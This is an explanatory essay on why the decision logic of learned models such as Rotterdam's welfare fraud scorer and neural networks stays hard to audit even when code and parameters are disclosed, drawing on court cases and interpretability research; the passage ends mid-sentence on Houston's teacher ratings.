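# Why AI decision logic is hard to verify even when source code and parameters are disclosed

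## What does an auditor receive, and what has to be verified?

Auditing an AI system means checking, usually from outside the organisation that built or runs it, whether the system does what it should. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against pre-existing standards. Governments and companies use AI systems to score loan applicants, to pick people for fraud investigations and to produce evidence for criminal trials. Critics of these systems have often started by demanding access to the files.

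When an operator discloses a model's source code and parameters, the auditor has the program, every number the model learned and perhaps the data it learned from, and can run the model on any case. Yet for many models the auditor still cannot say in general terms how the model decides, how it will treat a case that nobody has tried, or whether anyone should rely on its decisions.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learned model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years requesting the files behind such systems from governments across Europe. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it in a web file whose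 source code turned out to contain the actual records, without names or postcodes. The journalists then had the code, the model and the training inputs, a combination that The Markup describes as unavailable for most government algorithms.

### What the files contain

Source code is the program that people wrote. In a machine-learning system, it prepares the inputs, trains the model, runs it and delivers the output. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, including the number and kinds of steps and how they connect. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets within that plan. The training data are the past cases used in training. In Rotterdam, these were people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud".

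The code, architecture and parameters together determine the model's output for every possible input. This mapping from inputs to outputs is the model's decision logic. The training data play no part in the calculation once training ends, though they explain much about why the parameters have the values they do.

In an ordinary program, a reader can look for the line that refuses a loan below a certain income, but a learned model has no such line. Its source code contains a method for learning, which is much the same whatever the model is for. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) discusses an extreme case, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains and runs a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in about 200 lines of Python. Karpathy's opening comment describes the file as the complete algorithm and everything beyond it as efficiency. The same code can produce a model of first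 names or a (poor) model of court judgments, depending on the text it is trained on, and only the parameters differ. *Ling-2.6-1T*, an openly released language model, has a trillion parameters, and no programmer chose their values one by one.

Two families of model matter most here. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In a ReLU network that function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a unit with two inputs computes

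h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ the applicant's debt, both in thousands, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2 and b = −10. An income of 40 and a debt of 10 give 40 − 20 − 10 = 10, so the unit outputs 10. With a debt of 20 the total is −10, so the unit outputs zero, and a slightly higher income would not change that. This arithmetic is simple, but a network stacks many such units in layers. Each layer combines the outputs of the previous one using its own weights, so the effect of any one weight depends on which other units are active in a given case. The finished network's weights are all visible, as de Laat (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, but nobody can read off from them how much each input contributed to the outcome.

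The other family is the tree ensemble, which Rotterdam used. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case, ending at a "leaf" that holds a number. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, an account by the programmer who built a public interface to the model, follows a hypothetical recipient through one of its trees. The recipient had a first child before the age of 17.5, had lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days, and had fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results". After a few more tests, the recipient reaches a leaf with the value 0.0066.

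Anyone can follow one tree. Rotterdam's model had 500, each with up to nine questions, drawing on 315 input variables. Training built them in sequence, each tree correcting errors that the earlier ones had left, a technique called gradient boosting. The risk score is

score(x) = g(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x)),

where each f is the leaf value from one tree and g scales the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation, about a thousand people in an average year. Other ensembles let their trees vote instead of adding up their values. In both designs, de Laat notes, it no longer makes sense to pick out one tree as the important one, and the easy explanation that a single tree offered is gone.

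### What disclosure leaves opaque

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. Facchini and Termine give Burrell's names for two of them, "intentional corporate or state secrecy" and "technical illiteracy"; the third concerns the scale at which algorithms operate. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, discusses all three, and its author admits to having conflated them.

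Secrecy is the simplest obstacle to verification. Operators hide their systems to protect a commercial asset or to stop people from gaming the rules, and a change in the law can force them to disclose. How much disclosure the law should require is disputed. De Laat weighs privacy, gaming and competition and concludes that, for now, oversight bodies should see everything but the general public should not. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal Agent Problem* argues that much less secrecy is legitimate, because an operator can disclose in stages, in part, or only to some audiences. This dispute doesn't affect an auditor who already has the complete files.

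Most people cannot read source code, so publishing it does not enable them to check it. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests better schooling and specialist journalists as remedies. This is a smaller obstacle for an audit office with a budget, because it can hire people who read code.

The opacity that comes from scale and form remains even for those people. Hand-written software can become opaque in this way when large teams assemble it from older code and connect it to other systems. Learned models become opaque more directly. The public interface to the Rotterdam model, for example, can print the grounds for a score as text. For one score of 0.6661, the text is a single sentence of well over a hundred "because" clauses: because the number of outgoing phone calls is more than 25.5, because gender is "False", because age is between 47.5 and 64.5, and so on. Although the city is hiding nothing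 at that point, a reader who finishes the sentence still does not know which clauses mattered or what change would have lowered the score.

### Three questions for an audit

People who call for an AI system to be "verified" can mean quite different things by it, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

**Does the program compute what its operator says it computes?** This is a comparison between a description and a program, and New York City's DNA software failed it. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool in 2010 to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA. It reports a likelihood ratio,

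LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd),

the probability of the DNA evidence E if the defendant contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the defendant did not. Values above 1 point towards guilt. The program was supposed to multiply together the results from 15 locations on the genome.

For years the office refused to let defence experts see the code. A federal judge ordered its release to a defence team in 2016, and the reviewers found a function that nobody outside the office had known about. It dropped a location from the calculation whenever the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to 97 per cent or more in any one of four reference populations. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) compares the program's results with the function switched on and off. The function had discarded data in 104 of the 439 test mixtures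 from the office's own validation study, but in comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, the verbal rating of the evidence ("moderate", "strong" and so on) changed in only 2.9 per cent of cases. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the office had meant to disadvantage defendants. But the office had added the function in 2011 without telling the state commission that approved the software, and investigators used the tool in roughly 1,350 criminal cases.

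**Does the system meet a specification?** A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and verification in the strict sense means showing that the system meets it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, builds specifications from invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. For example, an invariant could be that changing only the applicant's gender never changes the decision.

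Somebody has to choose the specification, and the law seldom does so. As Kroll and colleagues observe, code is exact while statutes and policies are often vague, sometimes on purpose. Lighthouse Reports tested the Rotterdam model against two definitions of equal treatment. The simpler one, statistical parity, requires

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0),

where d = 1 means that the model flags a person as high risk and G marks membership of a group. The stricter comparison holds the person's other characteristics fixed as well. To apply it to gender, the journalists made two copies of the training records, turned everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, and scored both. Women came out 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

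The choice of definition can greatly change the verdict. On the simple comparison, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap came from other things that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that makes the model acceptable, and an auditor cannot settle the question by getting more access to the model.

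**Are the decisions valid for their use?** A system's outputs are valid if they predict or measure what the operator uses them for well enough to justify that use. Journalists could not determine this from the Rotterdam files because the city withheld the fraud labels on privacy grounds. They could show that women received higher scores than otherwise identical men, but not whether investigators found more violations among women. A system can do exactly what its operator announced, satisfy a written specification and still predict badly. Kroll and colleagues similarly distinguish showing that an authority applied the same rule to everybody from showing that the rule was a good one.

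### Is disclosure worth demanding?

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They were challenging what they saw as the dominant view among legal scholars, that transparency would solve the problem of accountability.

They give several reasons why disclosure is not sufficient. Experts can miss flaws in public code. Heartbleed, a common type of programming error in widely used internet security software, remained in public code for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. A program's behaviour can also depend on the other software around it, the time of day or random numbers, none of which a reader can see in the code. With machine learning, the code reveals only the learning method. They also argue that disclosure is not necessary, because designers can use cryptography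 to build a system that proves certain facts about itself while its details stay private.

That does not mean disclosure is useless, and the same article gives the reason. An auditor with query access can only submit inputs and look at outputs. An auditor who can also see the internals can run all the same tests and use the structure to choose better ones. The remark that code reveals little about a learned rule is also weaker when the operator hands over the parameters too, because the auditor then has the rule, although in a form that is very hard to use.

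*Transparency's AI Problem*, a Knight Institute essay on government use of AI, raises a different objection. It faults Kroll and colleagues for a notion of accountability that developers can satisfy by explaining their procedures, with no role for the public. The essay concedes that ordinary citizens will rarely understand disclosed files, but argues that disclosure creates work for people who can, such as specialist reporters and civil society groups.

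The evidence so far supports that answer. In New York, the first outside review of the code revealed the hidden function. In Rotterdam, the code included a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Age influenced the score more than any other variable, but the training records contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. An outsider with only query access could hardly have discovered either fact.

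However, the script and the New York DNA function were code that a person had written, and the shortage of young people could be found by counting rows. The function even had a descriptive name, CheckFrequencyForRemoval. If a model had learned during training to discard evidence in the same way, auditors would have had no function to find, only parameters whose combined effect was to discard it.

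## Can a trained model be rewritten as equations or if-then rules?

Both ReLU networks and tree ensembles can be rewritten as a finite list of if-then rules, each with a simple equation or number attached. The list gives the same output as the model for every possible input, and an auditor with access to the weights can write a program to generate the list. For all but the smallest models, though, it is far too long for anyone to read, and the shorter lists that people can read only approximate the model.

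### A network that fits in seven rules

Take a network that scores loan applicants on income, x₁, and debt, x₂, both in thousands. Between the inputs and the output it has one layer of three units, called hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 10)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 15)

h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 70)

score = 20 + h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃

The network has 13 parameters (the missing income term in h₂ counts as a weight of zero). Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case the "max" drops out and a plain linear expression remains. So for any given combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to one linear equation. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 turns on only the first unit, and the score is 20 + (x₁ − 2x₂ − 10), or x₁ − 2x₂ + 10, which comes to 30. The same equation holds for every other applicant who turns on only that unit. Together these applicants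 form a linear region. The full list has seven:

| x₁ − 2x₂ > 10? | x₂ > 15? | x₁ + x₂ > 70? | Then the score is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 20 |
| yes | no | no | x₁ − 2x₂ + 10 |
| no | yes | no | 50 − 2x₂ |
| yes | yes | no | x₁ − 4x₂ + 40 |
| yes | no | yes | 2x₁ − x₂ − 60 |
| no | yes | yes | x₁ − x₂ − 20 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 30 |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but the eighth (no, no, yes) is impossible. If debt is at most 15 and income is at most twice the debt plus 10, then income is at most 40. The two therefore add up to at most 55, which is below the 70 they would have to exceed.

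This table is nearly ideal for an auditor. Extra income never lowers anyone's score, because no equation has a negative number in front of x₁ and the score does not jump at the boundaries between regions. The table also shows that an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 30 would not raise their score by earning 15 more, which is much harder to see in the 13 parameters.

### How fast the list grows

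Each hidden unit in the example corresponds to a straight line across the plane of incomes and debts. The unit is on for points on one side of the line and off for points on the other. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces, and the second makes four. The third crosses both, so it runs through three pieces and cuts each in two, which makes seven. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) extends this to m lines, which produce at most C(m,2) + m + 1 pieces, where C(m,2) is the number of ways to choose two of the m lines.

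With three inputs the lines become planes, and with more they become hyperplanes, but the argument still works: a new hyperplane adds as many regions as it cuts in two. For one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + C(n,2) + … + C(n,d).

The formula comes from a 1975 theorem by Thomas Zaslavsky, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) applies to neural networks. The network reaches the maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, with no coincidences such as two being parallel.

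A small loan-scoring network with 10 inputs and 32 hidden units has 385 parameters: 320 weights from the inputs to the units, 32 constants, 32 weights from the units to the score, and one final constant. The formula gives at most 107,594,213 regions. Each region has its own equation with 11 numbers, so the rewriting can turn 385 numbers into more than a billion, before counting the conditions. Reading that many rules at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 204 years. Even counting a given network's rules can be difficult. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that exact counting is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most theorists doubt that one exists.

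A function with many linear regions can still have a short description. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₁₀| has 1,024 linear regions but fits on one line. A trained network might also have a short description, and AI systems have turned some networks back into compact code. But the region-by-region method will not find such a description, because it only writes out what the parameters already specify.

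### Trained networks have fewer regions than the maximum

For networks with several hidden layers, the theoretical maximum is much worse, because it grows exponentially with the number of layers. It is also misleading. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied how many regions such networks typically have. They proved an upper bound on the average density of regions in networks with random weights, and the bound does not depend on the number of layers. Their estimate for the total is about

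N^d / d!

where N is the number of hidden units in all layers together and d is the number of inputs.

One experiment tested whether training increases the number of regions. It used a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, for which the formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The network had to memorise random points with random labels, a task on which more regions should help. The count rose during training, but only by a small factor, and stayed far below the about 8 × 10²⁸ possible on-off combinations of 96 units.

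This is good evidence that depth adds much less complexity than the worst case allows. It does not apply to the 385-parameter network, which has only one hidden layer. Hanin and Rolnick note that for such networks, the number of regions over all possible inputs is the same for practically any choice of weights, trained or not. Their formula also has the number of inputs in the exponent, so with ten inputs instead of two, 96 units give more than ten trillion regions. A single hidden layer can produce every on-off combination of its units if there are at least as many inputs as units, as there would be in a 100-unit network using Rotterdam's 315 variables.

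A better reason to think that the full list overstates the problem is that a lender with 10,000 past applicants has cases in at most 10,000 regions, however many regions exist. Most of the others may never contain an applicant. But the next applicant can fall into a region that none of the previous 10,000 occupied, and the auditor wanted to learn, among other things, how the model treats untried cases.

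### The same network as a decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) proves that every neural network is a decision tree, a type of model with a reputation for being easy to follow. For a ReLU network, the tree first tests whether each unit in the first hidden layer is on, one unit at a time. Once those answers are fixed, every first-layer unit either passes its total through or contributes nothing, so each second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of the original inputs. Whether that unit is on is therefore also a yes-or-no test on the inputs. Repeating this for every layer produces a tree with one level per hidden unit and a linear equation at each leaf.

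A network with N hidden units therefore becomes a tree with N levels and up to 2^N leaves. The seven-rule network above gives eight leaves, one of which no input can reach. The 385-parameter network gives 2³² leaves, about 4.3 billion, and inputs can reach at most 2.5 per cent of them. Aytekin calls the tree for a first layer of 64 units "already intractable". The proof nominally covers networks with smooth activation functions too, but their trees need infinitely many branches at the first unit.

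The conversion is informative on toy problems. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units, using a close relative of ReLU, to reproduce the curve y = x² between −2.5 and 2.5. The equivalent decision tree had 16 leaves, but many of its tests were redundant (a branch that already requires x < −1.16 does not need to test whether x < 0.32). Removing them left five leaves, with one equation each. These equations showed that the network had not learned the curve's symmetry, and that it continues in a straight line below −1.16 and above 1, so its errors grow as x moves further outwards.

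A decision tree can also be represented as a network. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters. A network can thus store a huge tree very compactly, and converting the network to a tree loses that compactness.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) made the conversion practical for larger networks by building only the branches that cases in a data set use. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, compared with more than 10²³ gigabytes for an earlier exact method. On the data used to build it, the tree's outputs match the network's to within machine precision. But a new case may need a branch that the program never built, and then the tree gives no answer and the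 user has to go back to the network. Leaving out only the branches that no input can reach would keep the tree exact for every case, but would take much more memory and time.

Even the reduced trees are not readable. A test in one of Rotterdam's trees concerns a single variable, such as the number of days at an address, while a test in a converted network compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with zero, with different weights at each level. Monke and colleagues call the trees too complex to understand and use them to calculate how much each input contributed to an output.

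### Why 500 trees are not 500 rules

Tree ensembles are hard to rewrite as a rule list, even though they consist of if-then tests, because they add together the results of many trees. In an ordinary rule list, a case matches one rule, which determines the output, whereas in an ensemble like Rotterdam's, every case reaches a leaf in each of the 500 trees and no single leaf determines the output.

A rule that determines the model's output has to combine one leaf from each of the 500 trees. It has the form "if the case is in this leaf of the first tree, that leaf of the second, and so on, then the score is X." Two trees with eight leaves each allow up to 64 combinations, and 500 such trees allow up to 8⁵⁰⁰. The great majority of these are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring an age both under 30 and over 50.

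Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, count the possibilities more tightly. They collect every threshold that any tree applies to a variable. If there are kⱼ thresholds for variable j, they divide its range into kⱼ + 1 intervals, and the thresholds for all p variables together divide the possible inputs into

(k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (kₚ + 1)

boxes. The ensemble's output is constant within each box. With 315 variables and just one threshold for each, there would be 2³¹⁵ boxes, a number with 95 digits.

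Neighbouring boxes often have the same output, so a single tree can merge them. Vidal and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest tree that behaves exactly like a given ensemble, and ran it on ensembles of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. The ensembles averaged about 51 leaves in total. The equivalent single trees averaged 567 leaves when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. For a set of breast cancer records, the ensemble had 61 leaves and the single tree had 890, even when the algorithm minimised the number of leaves.

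For three of the six data sets, the smallest exact tree had fewer leaves than the ensemble it replaced. On credit data from the scoring company FICO, for example, the ensemble had 47 leaves and the tree about 39. An auditor with a small ensemble should therefore try the conversion before giving up. But the ensembles in these experiments voted for a category, so two boxes merge whenever they have the same winning category. Rotterdam's model produced a score, so its boxes merge only if their sums are equal. Finding the smallest tree is also NP-hard, as is checking that a proposed tree matches the ensemble on every input.

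Vidal and colleagues also removed every split that had no training cases on one side. The average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, while its accuracy on new data fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 per cent. So most of the exact tree described combinations that did not occur in the training data. Some of these are impossible (the article's example is a pregnant man), but others are just rare. The shorter tree is a good summary of how the ensemble treats ordinary cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to match the ensemble on the rest.

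### Shorter rules that are nearly right

Most work on rewriting models aims for a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original's behavior. The usual method, a form of distillation, is to run the original model on many cases and train a small decision tree to predict its outputs instead of the true outcomes. Rule extraction derives a list of if-then rules from the model's internal structure or its outputs. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms for a short formula that fits the outputs.

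The standard measure of success is fidelity, which *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines as the fraction of test cases on which the rules reproduce the model's output. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is the fraction of outputs that are correct. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which presents a rule extractor for neural networks, describes a network with 96.3 per cent accuracy whose extracted rules reached 94 per cent. The rules and the network may err on different cases, so with these accuracies they could disagree on anywhere from 2.3 to 9.7 per cent of cases.

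A set of rules must be longer to match a model more closely. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, a decision tree three tests deep matched a gradient-boosted ensemble on 92.1 per cent of held-out cases. Such a tree has at most eight rules, few enough to read in a minute. A deeper tree would have matched more often, but its rules would have been more complicated. A tree that matched the ensemble on every possible input would be the kind of exact tree that Vidal and colleagues computed.

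*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, which applied 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods to random forests of 500 trees, each grown independently on a random sample of the data. Across 11 simulated settings and 67 real or benchmark data sets, no method was best for every purpose. Nine of the twelve, as used there, learned only from the forest's outputs. An auditor with query access could do the same, so disclosing the parameters adds nothing for these methods.

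Mairhöfer and colleagues also measured whether a surrogate relied on the same variables as the forest, and this often conflicted with fidelity. In simulations with simple linear effects, a linear equation reproduced the forest's predictions well but matched its use of variables poorly. In two other simulations, a single tree taken from the forest matched its use of variables best but had the least accurate match to its predictions. This matters for questions about discrimination. In Rotterdam, being a parent tended to go with having been in a relationship. A surrogate could use one of these variables where the model used the other and still match most of the model's outputs, which would mislead an auditor about what the model penalised.

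Some methods try to explain only one decision at a time. The popular method LIME generates variations on a single case, runs the model on them and fits a simple equation to the results. A simple equation should fit better over a small area, but the area can still contain many linear regions. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured the fit around individual cases as the explained network gained layers. The fit of linear equations fell most steeply, while the fit of ordinary decision trees levelled off or dropped after two or three layers. Monke and colleagues' conversion gives the exact equation for each region, so they could compare LIME and two similar methods with it. The methods' estimates of each input's contribution differed from the exact values by more than 150 per cent of the average contribution, partly because the methods measure contributions from different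 starting points.

### What 95 per cent fidelity can hide

How far an auditor can rely on a readable surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity depends on how common the decisions under audit are. Rotterdam referred the highest-scoring tenth of recipients for investigation, so the rule "refer nobody" would have had 90 per cent fidelity. Among 10,000 recipients, the model would refer 1,000, and a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity would differ from it on 500. If those 500 were all people the model referred, the surrogate would miss half of the referrals.

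New York's DNA software is a real example of how a description can match most of a program's results while omitting one of its functions. A description that left out the software's undisclosed function would still have given the right verbal rating in 97.1 per cent of comparisons with people who had contributed DNA.

Surrogates are especially likely to omit rules for small groups. To keep the surrogates short, Mairhöfer and colleagues generally required every leaf of a tree to contain at least 10 per cent of the training cases, so a tree could have at most ten leaves and no group smaller than a tenth of the cases could have its own rule. In such a tree, the 52 people under 27 in Rotterdam's training records would share a leaf with many older people, even if the model treated the two groups quite differently.

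*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large pretrained networks for data in rows and columns, sets four stricter conditions for a faithful surrogate. The surrogate must follow the model's degrees of confidence as well as its final choices, come within three percentage points of its accuracy, and score at least 0.8 on kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance. "Refer nobody" scores zero on kappa, and the surrogate that misses half of the referrals scores about 0.64, so both fall short. The fourth condition requires access to the model's weights. Researchers disable the parts of the model that the rule does not mention and check that the rule still matches what remains, which catches rules that match for the wrong reasons.

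An auditor who has the model can also measure the surrogate's fidelity separately for the people the audit is about, and list the cases where the surrogate and the model disagree. Used this way, a surrogate is an easy source of guesses to check against the model itself. But the auditor has to think of the right group first, and nobody outside the New York office had reason to single out the samples that the undisclosed function affected.

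## Can people check a model by reading it?

People do find serious errors by reading programs and models, but mostly when the program or model is small or when they have a description to compare it with. A large learned model meets neither condition, and even a one-line formula can mislead a reader.

### What makes a model readable

Researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several meanings, two of which matter most to an auditor. A model is simulatable if a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models, puts shallow decision trees and short formulas in the simulatable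 group. Models that add up a separate curve for each input belong in the decomposable group.

Many people think of linear models as the readable kind. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a lender's model has this form and 5,000 inputs. To score one applicant by hand, an auditor would have to do 5,000 multiplications and add up the results, which would take almost 14 hours at ten seconds per input. The model therefore fails the test of simulatability, even though each step is simple arithmetic. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that a large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

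Lipton also points out that computing one output can be far easier than understanding the whole model, especially with trees, because each case follows only one path through a tree. Scoring one Rotterdam welfare recipient by hand would take a day or two, with at most 4,500 yes-or-no questions to answer (up to nine for each of 500 trees) and 500 numbers to add. But nobody could go through all the combinations of leaves that determine everyone else's scores.

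The lender's linear model does much better on decomposability, which may be the more useful property for an audit. Each weight is the amount the score changes, for every applicant, when that input rises by one and the others stay the same. If the weight on gender is zero, changing only an applicant's gender never changes the score, and the auditor can verify that specification by reading one number out of 5,001. In a ReLU network, an input's effect can differ from one linear region to the next, so no single number gives its effect for every applicant.

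The meaning of a weight depends on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, a model can associate flu vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, a model with zero weight on gender can still use other inputs that correlate with gender.

There is no standard way to measure how readable a model is. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes two ways researchers have measured simulatability. One is to ask people to estimate a model's output and record how far off they are, and the other is to ask them multiple-choice questions about it.

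### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online. The participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two inputs, and gave the price in dollars as

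350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

Some participants saw these weights, and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions much better than the other groups with a model. The reported test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely, even though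 most people would have been more accurate if they had copied them.

The last apartment was chosen to make the formula go wrong. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,516,000 because each extra bathroom adds $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. Most people would see that something was wrong, yet participants who could see the weights corrected the prediction less than those who could not. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in this experiment and about 0.3 in a second, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the US median.

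In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, tested an explanation by warning half of them that the trap apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overload people with information, so they pay less attention to the apartment.

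A later look at the first two experiments fits this explanation. People who saw all the weights of the eight-input model did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. One of those weights was negative, so an additional room lowered the predicted price. It corrected for the overlap between the number of rooms and the number of bedrooms, but a reader could easily have taken it for a mistake.

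These participants were laypeople pricing apartments, not auditors looking for faults. The researchers themselves read the model's weights, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed an apartment to exploit that error, which they say would have been harder with an opaque model. So the experiments don't show that auditors should avoid reading models. They raise more concern about a common safeguard, in which an official reviews each automated decision before it takes effect. Giving that official the formula may help less than warning them that the case is unusual.

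### Eight and a half years of reading

Courts have had to decide how much of a program's source code a defendant is entitled to read. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed samples of DNA. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, told the court that the program has about 170,000 lines of source code. He estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all. That figure assumes full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

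Perlin was arguing against disclosure, so the figure may be an overestimate. It also assumes a single reader going from the first line to the last, whereas experts review software by running it, following particular calculations through it and consulting the developers' records. The company's terms for an inspection would have prevented most of this. The defence expert could look at the code only under supervision and take notes only by hand, and faced an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for a breach. Nathaniel Adams, the systems engineer hired by the defence, objected that nobody could inspect the code rigorously without being able to compile and run it.

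The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey held that the defendant was entitled to the source code under a protective order, along with the records of the program's design, testing, bugs and changes. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, had told the court that such records would guide reviewers through the code.

People disagree about how often reading the code finds errors in this kind of software. According to the ruling, analysts found coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, after its makers had to reveal the code in 2015. Heimdahl and Matthews count at least thirteen faults. In a reply two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) denied that code review had found any of them. It said eleven were found through parallel calculation, in which someone works out the program's intermediate results separately and compares them with the program's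 own. In a later case, New Jersey prosecutors complained that Heimdahl had misrepresented what source-code review had achieved. Cybergenetics argues that releasing code does not help anyone assess reliability, because testers don't use it.

All of these parties had a stake in the answer. But even if STRmix is right about its own errors, that is a reason to give reviewers more than a printout, because they need a version of the program that shows intermediate results in order to compare them.

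### Two cases where reading worked

A case in New York also counts against the argument that reading is useless. Adams, an expert who reviewed the code of the city's Forensic Statistical Tool, found a function that discarded data. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* notes that this function conflicted with the method the laboratory had described in testimony, in journals and at conferences.

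The task was manageable partly because people had written the program by hand and had given the function a name that describes what it does. Adams also knew from the laboratory's published method what the code should contain, so anything extra stood out. And a reader can recognise that code drops a location from the calculation even without knowing what every other line does.

Reading the code revealed that the function existed but not how much it affected the results. The judge later unsealed the code at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published it (*Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). The *Pickett* ruling says that the review showed the software to be unreliable, a stronger conclusion than Matthews and colleagues reached when they measured the function's effect.

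The other case, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), concerned a formula that Idaho used to set individual Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some of them sued after the state cut their budgets. A federal court found that the state had built the formula on unreliable data and that using it violated the recipients' right to due process. The formula was also compact, a calculation that turned answers from a needs assessment into a sum of money. The decisive fault was in the records behind it, which a person could examine without knowing how the numbers interacted.

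In both cases, then, the fault was a choice that somebody had made and that left a readable trace in code or records.

### When one score depends on everyone's data

A person who can read a program may still be unable to check one of its results if the result also depends on other people's data. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. The system compares the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average. It then divides the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

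index = EVAAS score / standard error

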